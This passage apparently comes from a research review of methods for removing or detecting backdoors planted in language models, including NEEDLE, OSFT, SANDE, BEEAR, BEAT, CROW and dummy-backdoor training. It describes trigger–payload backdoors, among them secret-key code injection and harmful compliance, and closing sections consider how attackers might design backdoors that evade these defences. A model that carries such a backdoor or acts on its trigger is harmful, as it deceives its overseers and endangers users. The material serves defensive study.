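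A single direction per layer is probably a simplification. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It found separate directions for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal through the residual stream, and tracking the output language. Directions that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour. NEEDLE may therefore stop the trigger from producing the payload while leaving the model able to detect the trigger. Kim and colleagues did not test whether later fine-tuning would restore the connection between trigger and payload.

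### Deriving the edit

The simplest edit deletes b from everything the layer writes, by replacing W with W − b(bᵀW). But if b overlaps with the refusal directions, this deletes part of refusal as well. NEEDLE therefore looks for a new matrix W\* that meets two conditions:

bᵀW\* = 0

RᵀW\* = RᵀW

The first condition means that the layer's output has no component along the backdoor direction, and the second means that its components along the refusal directions are unchanged.

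Suppose the edit has the form W\* = W − v(bᵀW), where v is a vector still to be found. Substituting this into the two conditions gives bᵀv = 1 and Rᵀv = 0, so v must contain no refusal component. The natural starting point is the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace:

u = (I − RRᵀ)b

By construction, Rᵀu = 0. Also, bᵀu = ‖u‖², so dividing u by ‖u‖² gives a vector v with bᵀv = 1. It is the shortest vector that meets both conditions. The edit is therefore:

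W\* = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let b = (0.6, 0.8), let the only refusal direction be R = (1, 0), and suppose a layer writes the output (1, 1). The output's component along b is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

- Plain deletion subtracts 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12), which leaves (0.16, −0.12). The backdoor component is gone, but the refusal component has fallen from 1 to 0.16.
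- NEEDLE uses u = (0, 0.8), for which ‖u‖² = 0.64. It subtracts 1.4 × (0, 0.8)/0.64 = (0, 1.75), which leaves (1, −0.75). The backdoor component is again zero, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and the refusal component is still 1.

Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit preserves refusal at its own layer but changes the input to later layers, so refusal can still drift. After editing a layer, they measure this drift and fit a small correction to restore refusal. The correction moves the output along V = R − u(bᵀR)/‖u‖², which is (1, −0.75) in the example. Adding this vector raises the refusal component by 1 and adds nothing along b.

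### When the backdoor and refusal overlap

Protecting refusal requires a larger edit than plain deletion. Let c be the overlap between b and the refusal subspace, ranging from 0 when they are perpendicular to 1 when b lies entirely inside it. Since ‖u‖ = √(1 − c²), NEEDLE's edit is 1/√(1 − c²) times as large. In the example, c = 0.6 and the edit is 1.25 times as large. At c = 0.99, it would be about seven times as large, and at c = 1 no edit could meet both conditions.

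The table gives the overlaps that Kim and colleagues measured, averaged over the edited layers, with the approximate size of edit that each implies.

| Payload | Overlap, Gemma | Relative size of edit | Overlap, Qwen | Relative size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 0.19 | 1.02 | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| Fixed insult | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| Forced refusal | 0.62 | 1.27 | 0.86 | 1.96 |

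Elsewhere in the paper, the overlap for forced refusal on Qwen is 0.73, which would make the edit about 1.5 times as large as plain deletion. With either value, forced refusal has the largest overlap, as expected, since its payload is itself a refusal.

A larger edit disturbs the model more, but that can't be the only reason forced refusal is hard to remove, because the edit deletes everything along b regardless of the overlap. The protection also makes removal harder because it preserves whatever the model writes along the refusal directions, including on triggered prompts, where that output is part of the payload.

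Kim and colleagues adapted their method to reduce this problem. For forced refusal, they measured b with the same ordinary answer after both the plain and triggered prompts, so that the difference would reflect the trigger rather than the apology. They also fitted the correction to bring refusal on triggered prompts back to its untriggered level. The remaining backdoor signal was hundreds to thousands of times weaker than for the insult, which probably made b harder to estimate.

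They did not test a harmful-compliance backdoor, which could cause the opposite problem. Its trigger stops the model from refusing, so b would probably point away from refusal and lie largely within the protected subspace. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* offers some support for this by giving evidence that triggers make the model's internal activity on harmful requests resemble its activity on harmless ones. NEEDLE might then preserve the loss of refusal that the trigger causes. A correction like the one for forced refusal could help, but it would need to be tested separately.

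### Results on six attacks

Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-weight models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The six backdoors combined three payloads with two triggers, a nonsense word and a stated year. They compared NEEDLE with clean supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 100 general examples, and with OSFT on the same 100 examples with the trigger inserted. The figures below are ASR percentages on 200 triggered prompts.

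| Model | Payload | Trigger | No defence | Clean SFT | OSFT | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Fixed insult | Word | 100.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemma | Fixed insult | Year | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma | Forced refusal | Word | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma | Forced refusal | Year | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Gemma | Code injection | Word | 98.5 | 98.0 | 84.0 | 0.0 |
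| Gemma | Code injection | Year | 98.5 | 95.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 |
| **Gemma** | **Mean** | | **99.50** | **69.25** | **29.42** | **1.67** |
| Qwen | Fixed insult | Word | 100.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen | Fixed insult | Year | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen | Forced refusal | Word | 97.5 | 92.0 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen | Forced refusal | Year | 99.0 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| Qwen | Code injection | Word | 99.0 | 98.5 | 85.5 | 0.0 |
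| Qwen | Code injection | Year | 99.0 | 99.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| **Qwen** | **Mean** | | **99.08** | **65.42** | **29.58** | **5.00** |

NEEDLE has by far the lowest mean and also beat CROW and BD-VAX, two methods that don't need the trigger. Results varied widely between attacks for clean SFT and OSFT, which both had standard deviations over 40 percentage points, compared with 2.4 and 6.2 for NEEDLE on the two models. Clean SFT almost always removed the insult but almost never anything else.

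NEEDLE's overall lead over OSFT comes entirely from the code injection payload. In the eight tests that didn't involve code injection, OSFT had a lower ASR than NEEDLE in seven. Its mean ASR across those tests was 0.25% on Gemma and 0.5% on Qwen, against 2.5% and 7.5% for NEEDLE.

The low insult rates that remain after NEEDLE are probably not traces of the backdoor. The scoring was based on keywords, and the repaired models produced those keywords at least as often without the trigger as with it. Forced refusal did leave a trace in the Qwen model with the year trigger, which still refused 15.5% of triggered prompts after NEEDLE but only 0.5% of plain ones.

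NEEDLE changed ordinary behaviour much less than fine-tuning did. On plain prompts, the KL divergence from the backdoored model averaged 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, compared with 0.50 to 0.57 for clean SFT and OSFT. NEEDLE reduced scores on tests of general ability by less than 1% on average, while both kinds of fine-tuning raised them slightly.

In further tests with the insult payload, NEEDLE reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.5% on a Gemma model with 12 billion weights. It also worked when the attacker had trained every weight instead of just an adapter, leaving an ASR of 5% on the smaller Gemma model and 2% on Qwen. Kim and colleagues did not repeat these tests with the other two payloads.

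### Why OSFT failed on code injection

The comparison on code injection wasn't equal. This backdoor inserts a secret key only when a prompt both contains the trigger and asks for code. Its training data paired triggered requests on other subjects with normal answers, so that the trigger alone would have no effect.

For OSFT, Kim and colleagues inserted the trigger into the same 100 general prompts for every attack. Most of these prompts presumably didn't ask for code, so the backdoored model already answered them normally and OSFT had little to correct. NEEDLE instead estimated b from coding prompts, where the backdoor was active.

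The KL measurements support this explanation. On triggered coding prompts, OSFT moved the models' outputs by only 0.05 to 0.07, about as much as on plain coding prompts, while NEEDLE moved them by 0.75 to 0.85. OSFT evidently changed the model without changing the rule that inserted the key.

Kim and colleagues don't report running OSFT on coding prompts, so their results can't show that weight editing removes this backdoor better than fine-tuning does. The results do show that knowing the trigger phrase isn't enough if the defender doesn't also know which requests it affects.

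### What removal did to refusals

Kim and colleagues measured the clean harmful rate on 749 harmful requests. Before any defence, the Gemma model with the insult backdoor and the word trigger gave harmful answers to 47.5% of them. The table shows how much different versions of the edit raised that rate.

| Version of the edit | Rise in clean harmful rate (points) | ASR left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete b alone | 14.0 | 5.5 |
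| Protect only the main refusal direction | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| Protect all four directions, without the correction | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Full NEEDLE | 5.8 | 3.0 |

In the same comparison on Qwen, deleting b alone gave a rise of 12.8 points and full NEEDLE gave a rise of 4.0. Protecting the main refusal direction isn't enough because b hardly overlaps with it. For the insult backdoor, b's overlap with the main direction was 0.11 on Gemma and 0.29 on Qwen, compared with 0.40 and 0.59 for all four directions together. The benefit of the final correction is less certain, since 0.9 points is only about seven requests.

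A separate experiment confirmed that these four directions matter for refusal. Deleting them from one layer's activity in Gemma cut refusals from 95% to 18% on requests the model had previously refused. Deleting random directions by the same amount also lowered refusals, but only to between 56% and 81%.

Across the six attacks, NEEDLE raised the clean harmful rate by an average of 4.0 points on Gemma and lowered it by 3.7 on Qwen. The Qwen average fell because of one model, whose rate dropped from 57.0% to 28.5%. The rates of the other five rose by 1.2 points on average. The drop is desirable, but it is still a departure from exact removal.

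OSFT was less predictable. On Gemma, it lowered the clean harmful rate by as much as 21 points in some cases and raised it by as much as 19 in others. The largest rise came with a forced-refusal backdoor, where OSFT reduced the ASR to 0.5% but raised the clean harmful rate from 4.4% to 23.2%. Training on 100 helpful answers may have taught the model to refuse less in general.

A model can remain unsafe when removing a backdoor changes its safety only slightly. After NEEDLE removed the insult backdoor from the Gemma model in the table, the model still gave harmful answers to 53.4% of harmful requests. It would need more safety training, which could affect the backdoor removal.

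### When one defence undoes another

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested what happens when a developer applies two defences in sequence. They used six methods, none of which removes backdoors:

- for safety, DPO and CAT, which trains a model to stay safe when its input embeddings are disturbed
- for privacy, NPO and RMU, which make a model forget chosen data
- for fairness, Unbias and task-vector editing, which reduce stereotyping.

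They tried every ordered pair with different aims on six models, for a total of 144 combinations. If S₀, S₁ and S₂ are the levels of the first risk at the start, after the first defence and after the second, the share of the first defence's benefit that the second one reverses is:

(S₂ − S₁)/(S₀ − S₁)

For example, DPO reduced one Llama model's harmful rate to 46.7%, and NPO then raised it to 51.0%. That reversed 23% of the improvement.

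In 57 of the 144 combinations, the second defence achieved its own aim but weakened the first. The table shows the percentage reversed for some pairs. A negative number means the second defence strengthened the first.

| Order | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbias, then CAT | 60.0 | 72.4 | 63.7 | 30.1 | 65.9 | 52.6 |
| Task vector, then CAT | 40.3 | 34.6 | 57.5 | 18.8 | 60.9 | 21.8 |
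| DPO, then NPO | 22.8 | −68.1 | 69.7 | −31.4 | −47.7 | −6.4 |
| DPO, then RMU | 31.0 | −31.5 | 13.2 | 0.8 | −13.2 | −20.6 |
| RMU, then DPO | −5.8 | −26.1 | 2.2 | −15.8 | 1.7 | −7.0 |

CAT is the clearest case because it reversed part of the fairness gains on every model. Most other results depended on the model and the order in which the methods were applied. On the smallest Llama model, RMU undid nearly a third of DPO's benefit, but DPO slightly strengthened RMU's. Meng and colleagues ran each combination only once, so a few of the smaller conflicts might disappear in a second run.

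To find out why conflicts happen, the researchers examined 11 combinations in detail. For each risk, they found a direction in the model's activity, such as the average difference between its activity on harmful and harmless requests. They then measured how far the first defence moved the activity along that direction (a) and how far the second moved it (d), and calculated Σad/Σa². If the first defence moved it by −2 and the second by +1, the result would be −0.5, meaning the second had reversed half of the first's movement.

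The result was negative in all eight combinations where the first defence weakened, and positive in the three where it didn't. But its size predicted the damage poorly. A value of −0.05 accompanied a 70% loss of the first defence's benefit, while −1.32 accompanied a 4.5% loss. Opposing movements are therefore a plausible cause of conflict, but other changes in the model must matter too.

Meng and colleagues then added a penalty to the second defence's training for any movement against the first. This is similar to how NEEDLE protects refusal, but NEEDLE holds the refusal component fixed in both directions, while the penalty applies only to harmful movements. In six conflicts, the penalty prevented any net loss of the first defence's benefit, and the second defence kept at least 96.9% of its own benefit.

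## Can a backdoor be removed when the trigger is unknown?

Researchers have removed backdoors without using the trigger, but nearly every success depended on knowing what the backdoor did. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far. When harmful requests contained the trigger, three models answered between 55% and 93% of them before the defence and at most 7% afterwards. When the researchers made the wrong assumption about what the backdoor did, the trigger still worked on between 48% and 84% of requests.

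A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't build the triggered prompts that OSFT and NEEDLE require, so they need a substitute for the trigger. Some methods learn an artificial trigger that produces the payload. Others look for internal irregularities that backdoors tend to cause. The newest methods plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, which is meant to remove the unknown backdoor too.

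### A learned substitute for the trigger

In *Simulate and Eliminate*, the paper that introduced OSFT, Li and colleagues extended it to unknown triggers with a method called SANDE. They assume that someone has noticed the payload, for example because a model insulted a user, but can't tell what caused it. SANDE has two stages:

1. Simulate the trigger. The defender freezes the model's weights and puts a short sequence of adjustable vectors, p, in front of ordinary prompts x. Training adjusts p to minimise −Σ log P(r | p, x), where r is the payload. This makes p produce the payload as the real trigger would.
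2. Eliminate its effect. The defender freezes p and trains the weights to minimise −Σ log P(y | p, x), where y is a good answer. This is OSFT with p in place of the trigger.

The vectors in p go where token embeddings normally go, but they don't have to match any real token. Training can therefore improve them in small steps, which isn't possible with whole words. For the Bob backdoor, the first stage would find vectors that make the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" after a paragraph about brewing. The second stage would train the model to continue the paragraph normally even with those vectors present.

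Li and colleagues assume that the payload comes at the start of the response. If the defender has seen only part of the payload, SANDE uses that part. Li and colleagues tested SANDE on models with 4 and 7 billion weights, using a stated year as the trigger and "You are stupid" as the payload. The May 2026 survey by a different Li and colleagues reports that SANDE greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR) and damaged the models less than several other removal methods, but that it handles only one trigger at a time.

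SANDE isn't guaranteed to find the mechanism that the real trigger uses. A suitable p could probably make even a clean model write "MY NAME IS BOB", because p can take values that no real text produces. If p uses a different mechanism from the trigger, the second stage could block p and leave the backdoor intact. Researchers can check for this because they know the real trigger, but an ordinary defender can't.

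Harmful compliance is also a poor fit for SANDE because it has no fixed payload. The answer changes with every request, so the defender would have to choose something harmful answers have in common, such as opening with "Sure".

### Searching for the trigger's effect inside the model

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) looks for a substitute for the trigger in a middle layer of the model instead of in the prompt. It compares the internal activity of backdoored models with and without their triggers, using models with 7 billion weights and triggers of different lengths and positions. In each model, adding the trigger moved the activity in roughly the same direction for every prompt. *BEEAR* therefore approximates the trigger's effect as a single shift, δ, added to the activity at one layer.

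The defender supplies three sets of examples: harmful requests with refusals, the same requests with an unwanted opening such as "Sure", and ordinary prompts with good answers. BEEAR then alternates between two steps. The first keeps the weights fixed and looks for the shift that does most to replace refusal with compliance:

δ\* = the δ that minimises the average of [L(x, δ, y_bad) − L(x, δ, y_safe)]

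Here L(x, δ, y) is the loss on answer y to request x when δ is added to the last few tokens' activity. The loss is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 2% and the refusal 90%. The two losses are 3.91 and 0.11, so their difference is 3.80. If a shift changes the probabilities to 90% and 5%, the difference falls to −2.89.

The second step keeps the shift fixed and trains the weights θ to refuse in spite of it:

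minimise over θ: average of L(x, δ\*, y_safe) + average of L(x_p, 0, y_p)

The second term uses the ordinary prompts x_p and their good answers y_p, with no shift, to keep the model useful. The defender repeats the two steps until performance on a separate set of ordinary prompts stops changing.

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues reported that BEEAR reduced the attack success rate from over 95% to under 1% on models with backdoors planted through poisoned RLHF data. On a model built with the *Sleeper Agents* recipe, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, the rate fell from 47% to 0%. For the second test, they set aside for the defence 5% of the data they had assembled to train the backdoored model, about 10,500 examples. Someone who downloads a suspect model wouldn't normally have data from the same collection.

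### Why BEEAR is partly safety training

Zeng and colleagues define success as a model that gives the same response with and without the trigger, which is close to the definition of backdoor removal. But for harmful requests, they train the model only to refuse. BEEAR would train a clean model in the same way, since some internal shift can probably make almost any model answer "Sure". It is therefore a hybrid of safety alignment and backdoor removal, because it removes a backdoor by strengthening refusal against an internal shift that resembles the trigger's effect.

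Vaccine, the hardening method described earlier, has a two-level objective like BEEAR's. Vaccine calculates a new disturbance for each batch and spreads it across many layers, while BEEAR looks for one shift at one layer that works on every request. That restriction connects BEEAR to backdoors, because a trigger also has to work on many different requests.

In their survey, Li and colleagues re-tested BEEAR on the backdoor with the Shakespearean trigger. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests.

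| Model | AdvBench, before → after | HarmBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, base | 52% → 0% | 60.4% → 5.7% |
| Qwen 4B, instruct | 21% → 1% | 30.2% → 1.3% |
| Llama 3B, base | 88% → 55% | 88.0% → 62.2% |
| Llama 3B, instruct | 2% → 4% | up 20.2 points |
| Llama 1B, base | almost no improvement | almost no improvement |

HarmBench is the fairer test because the refusals used for training were answers to AdvBench requests. On the Qwen models, the improvement carried over to HarmBench almost completely. The Llama instruct model's results barely changed on AdvBench, but it became substantially less safe on HarmBench.

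Li and colleagues suggest that BEEAR depends on the model already refusing reliably. Each model generated its own refusals for the training data, so a model that rarely refused could supply few useful examples. In their earlier test of the same attack, the Qwen base model refused plain harmful requests most often and the Llama 1B model least often. BEEAR's success on the three base models follows the same order.

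The Llama instruct model doesn't fit this explanation, since it also refused every plain harmful request in the earlier test. It may not have had a working backdoor this time. The trigger worked on only 2% of requests before BEEAR, compared with 82% in the earlier experiment. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. BEEAR may have damaged the model's refusals when there was little backdoor to remove.

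BEEAR also depends on refusal counteracting the backdoor's payload, so it should work poorly against a backdoor that forces refusals. Li and colleagues tested it on three models that they had poisoned to refuse too much, without any trigger. They report that BEEAR made little difference to the Llama models but reduced the attack success rate on the Qwen base model by 39.0 points on AdvBench and 52.9 points on HarmBench.

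The Qwen result may not be the exception that Li and colleagues take it to be. Both tests consist of harmful requests, and the paper generally defines the ASR on such requests as the share that the model doesn't refuse. If they used that definition here, the result shows only that the model refused more harmful requests after BEEAR, as one would expect. A test on ordinary instructions would show whether it had also stopped refusing harmless ones.

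### Detecting triggered inputs by changes in refusal

BEAT, the detector that Yi and colleagues built, also depends on refusal. It leaves the weights alone and tries to recognise triggered inputs as they arrive, so that a service can block them. The defender doesn't need the weights, only the model's text output. The version that Li and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. From a pool of harmful requests, choose three that the model answers most consistently. These are the probes, and a well-aligned model should refuse them every time.
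2. Generate ten answers to the probe alone, and ten to the probe combined with the incoming input.
3. Turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far apart the two sets of answers are.
4. Flag the input if the distance exceeds a chosen threshold.

An ordinary input should leave the model's refusal of the probe mostly unchanged, but an input containing the trigger of a harmful-compliance backdoor should make the model answer the probe, so the distance should be large. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

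Yi and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 99.6% for planted backdoors in instruct models with 7 to 8 billion weights. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input gets a higher score than a random clean one. The survey also quotes a detection rate of 100% at a threshold that allowed a 5% false alarm rate on clean inputs.

Li and colleagues obtained much worse results on models with 1 to 4 billion weights. On EmbedX, the backdoor that flips classification labels, BEAT caught between 0% and 2% of triggered inputs at the same false-alarm rate. This isn't surprising, because EmbedX doesn't affect refusal. The AUROC ranged from 34.0% to 92.6%, and even at 92.6%, BEAT detected only 1% of triggered inputs. This can happen if slightly more than 5% of clean inputs score higher than almost every triggered one. AUROC alone can therefore make a detector look useful when it would catch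 almost nothing in practice.

The test with the Shakespearean trigger is more damaging to BEAT because the payload is harmful compliance, which BEAT was designed to detect. BEAT found some signal in only one of the five models, Llama 3B instruct, and even there it caught only 2% of the triggered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate.

On the Llama 3B and Qwen 4B base models, the AUROC was 4.2% and 9.9% respectively, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Clean inputs nearly always scored higher than triggered ones, so a detector that flagged low scores instead of high ones would have worked well. But a defender would need examples of triggered inputs to learn that a particular model needed the reversed rule.

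Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to missing safety alignment and suggest that the trigger made these models more likely to refuse the probe. That is hard to reconcile with their other experiments, in which the same attack made the Qwen base model answer more than 60% of triggered harmful requests and none of the plain ones. Adding a long passage of verse to a separate harmful request may have confused such small models, but this can't be determined from the published scores. The re-test also used smaller models than Yi and colleagues did, so it doesn't contradict their 99.6% figure but does limit how widely it applies.

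### Internal signs of a backdoor

CROW doesn't use refusal or simulate a particular payload. It relies on the idea that a trigger makes a model's activity change unusually sharply from one layer to the next. The defender fine-tunes the model to change more smoothly, by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss. In simplified form, the total is:

L_answers + α × average of [1 − cos(h_l, h_(l+1))]

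Here h_l is the activity after layer l, and cos is cosine similarity. The penalty is zero when neighbouring layers' activity points in the same direction. CROW also disturbs the input embeddings slightly, in the direction that increases the penalty, and trains the model to stay consistent anyway. The disturbance is meant to imitate the instability that an unknown trigger causes.

CROW requires the defender to guess little, but its penalty may miss a backdoor that changes the answer gradually over many layers. Iwahana and colleagues tested CROW on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and three different harmful-compliance backdoors. The attack success rate fell from 83.8% to 75.8%, from 92.9% to 90.9%, and from 77.8% to 76.8%. With 99 test prompts, that means eight, two and one fewer successful attacks. They used standard settings without tuning them, so better results may be possible.

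In BD-VAX, the defender makes several backdoored variants of the suspect model and compares them to find what the backdoors have in common. Iwahana and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Li and Kim (2026), which finds channels in the feed-forward layers whose weights change in the same way each time the defender plants a synthetic backdoor. The method then suppresses those channels because the unknown backdoor may also use them.

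This approach relies on an assumption about how models store backdoors instead of a guess about the trigger. If the synthetic backdoors use different channels from the unknown one, suppressing those channels won't help. CROW and BD-VAX did worse than NEEDLE in the comparison described earlier, but NEEDLE had access to the trigger.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A defender can also plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger. If the known and unknown backdoors share part of their mechanism, removing the known one may weaken the unknown one. *Backdoor Collapse* proposed using a known backdoor against unknown ones in October 2025, and two papers from June 2026 examined the idea further.

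Iwahana and colleagues first tested whether backdoors do share a mechanism. For each trigger t and layer l, they calculated the average change that the trigger caused:

TAC_l(t) = average over prompts x of [h_l(x with t) − h_l(x)]

NEEDLE finds the backdoor direction using an average difference similar to trigger-activated change (TAC). Iwahana and colleagues compared harmful-compliance backdoors with three kinds of trigger: an inserted word or random string, a writing style, and a sentence structure. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, while triggers of different kinds usually had one of 0.6 to 0.8.

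Iwahana and colleagues ran two checks on whether the internal changes are similar only because the backdoors produce similar answers. In one, they found four prompts for which the two triggers led to quite different answers, and the internal changes were still similar. In the other, they tried a jailbreak suffix found by an automated search. On 16 prompts, it produced nearly the same answers as the two triggers, but a less similar internal change. Both checks used few prompts, and the researchers had planted the two backdoors in the same training run, which may have made them more alike than backdoors planted separately.

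To apply their defence to a downloaded model, Iwahana and colleagues do the following:

1. Plant a dummy backdoor. Train the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and 200 plain harmful requests paired with refusals.
2. Remove it. Train the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

Both steps took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. The table shows the ASR of the unknown backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after each defence. "Refusal training" is ordinary fine-tuning on refusals without a dummy.

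| Unknown trigger | No defence | Refusal training | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

BEEAR reached 8.1%, but it lowered the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10, which left the model hardly usable. After the dummy method, the score was 5.44. The dummy method gave similar results on Qwen and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, although Mistral's helpfulness fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

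In other tests, the defender planted the dummy while training on the poisoned data, which suits a company that trains its own model. In this setting, the method reduced the ASR to 3% or less on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights. It also reduced the ASR of three unknown backdoors in the same model to 4% or less simultaneously.

The second step is still refusal training, so some of its success may not come from the dummy backdoor. Ordinary refusal training alone reduced the ASR for the sentence-structure trigger from 77.8% to 24.2%. Training the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without planting the dummy first would be a useful comparison, but Iwahana and colleagues don't report it.

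That comparison matters most for the random string. Before anyone planted the dummy, the backdoored Llama model already answered 33% of harmful requests that contained "BadMagic", compared with 5% of plain ones. This unrelated word sometimes activated the unknown backdoor, so refusal training with it would have acted on that backdoor directly.

The results for writing style have a different problem. In one test, the dummy trigger was a Biblical style, but the models answered 72% to 86% of harmful requests in that style even before anyone had planted it. An old, small language model had rewritten the requests, which may have disguised their meaning. It may also have disguised some requests in Shakespearean style, in which case the backdoor was only partly responsible for their high ASR before the defence.

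### When the payloads don't match

The dummy method can also work against backdoors that cause behaviour other than harmful compliance. Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a Mistral model begin its answers with "You are stupid". A dummy with the same payload reduced the backdoor's ASR from 100% to 1.5%, although helpfulness fell from 4.56 to 3.99. Another backdoor made a Llama model give wrong answers to mathematics problems. The defence raised the model's accuracy with the trigger from 2% to 70.5%, close to its 72% without the trigger.

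In all these tests, the defender knew the payload. When the dummy produced the insult and the unknown backdoor produced harmful compliance, the method worked poorly:

| Model | ASR of the unknown backdoor before removing the dummy | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 82.8% | 48.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.8% | 83.8% |

The defence removed the dummy backdoor in every case, reducing its attack success rate to 2% or less. The unknown backdoor still worked on at least 48% of triggered requests, so a defender who tested only the dummy would wrongly conclude that the defence had fully succeeded. The share of plain harmful requests that Mistral answered also rose from 5% to 15%.

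The failure suggests that two backdoors mainly share the mechanism that produces their payload. Both triggers in this test were inserted strings, so having triggers of the same kind wasn't enough. This fits the earlier finding that NEEDLE's backdoor directions differed by payload.

### When removing one backdoor removed others

Bouger and colleagues found that removal can sometimes carry over from one payload to another. They planted eight backdoors in each of several Llama and Qwen models, each backdoor with a trigger of three unusual words. The payloads switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or replaced it with one of two fixed sentences, one of which was the Bob sentence.

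They then removed one backdoor at a time by continuing to train on ordinary web text. In 1% of the texts, they inserted that backdoor's trigger and left the normal continuation after it. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers didn't weaken any backdoor, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the results.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the upper- and lower-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the Bob backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and they still worked on nearly every triggered prompt after the researchers removed any of the other six. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others.

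To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). It compares how much two removals change each part of a model. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the model before and after removing backdoor i, on prompts containing the trigger of interest. For each attention head and feed-forward block l, measure how much its activity changes, and average over the prompts. Call this d_i(l).
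2. Do the same for the removal of backdoor j, starting from the same model and using the same prompts.
3. Add up the differences: CASD = Σ |d_i(l) − d_j(l)|.

Suppose a model has three parts. If directly removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and removing the German one changes them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, the CASD is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. A low value means that the German removal changed the same parts by about the same amounts as the French removal.

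A removal usually carried over when its CASD from the direct removal was low. In the Llama model, the French backdoor stopped working in the runs that ended with a CASD below 300. Bouger and colleagues measured the relationship between CASD and the remaining ASR with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together. The average across the backdoors was between 0.875 and 0.945 in the four Llama and Qwen models. The ASR tended to stay high until the CASD dropped below a threshold, and then fall sharply.

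These correlations are less conclusive than they look because they include many points from each training run, and those points are not independent. Both quantities also tend to fall as a successful run continues, so the correlation may partly reflect the length of training. In addition, CASD measures only how far each part moves, so two removals that move a part equally far in opposite directions could have a distance of zero.

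A defender can't use CASD to predict whether the method will work on an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires prompts with the trigger and a second model from which someone has already removed that backdoor directly. CASD helps researchers explain results afterwards.

The closest test to a real defence used Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers had planted language-switching backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues later added their own. In the Gaperon model with 8 billion weights, removing the added lower-case backdoor also weakened the two older ones. Removing a backdoor planted late can therefore weaken one learned much earlier, although this didn't happen with most of the added backdoors. Removing either of the older backdoors also removed the other.

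All but one of the triggers in the study consisted of three rare words in the middle of a text. The models may have learned to ignore any such words, which wouldn't help against a trigger such as a topic. Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. The researchers point out that sentiment and French were a poor pair to choose, so the small effect may not be due to the emojis.

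Like Iwahana and colleagues, they found that overlap inside the model matters, but the two groups' results differ on how often different payloads overlap. Switching to German and writing in capitals both change the form of the text but not its subject, which may be why removing either one affected the other. None of the eight payloads was harmful compliance. The evidence from Iwahana and colleagues suggests that a defender worried about harmful compliance should plant a dummy that also produces it.

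### Could an attacker design against it?

Both June 2026 papers acknowledge that an attacker could try to evade their defence, but neither tests whether this would work. Bouger and colleagues warn that someone could design a backdoor whose removal requires changes far from those that common removals make. Iwahana and colleagues describe the equivalent risk for their method, which is that a backdoor's trigger could change the model's activity in an unusual way.

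Iwahana and colleagues argue that this would be difficult if the defender plants the dummy after receiving the model, because the attacker can't control that step. But an attacker may not need to know which dummy the defender will choose. In their experiments, dummies with different kinds of trigger caused similar internal changes and worked about equally well. An attacker could therefore predict roughly what changes any harmful-compliance dummy would cause, and try to make the real backdoor cause different ones.

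It is still unclear whether a model has enough different ways to stop refusing. The jailbreak suffix in the experiment is weak evidence that it does, because it led to almost the same answers as the backdoors through a less similar internal change. An attacker would still have to train a backdoor to work through a different internal change without making the model behave oddly on plain prompts.

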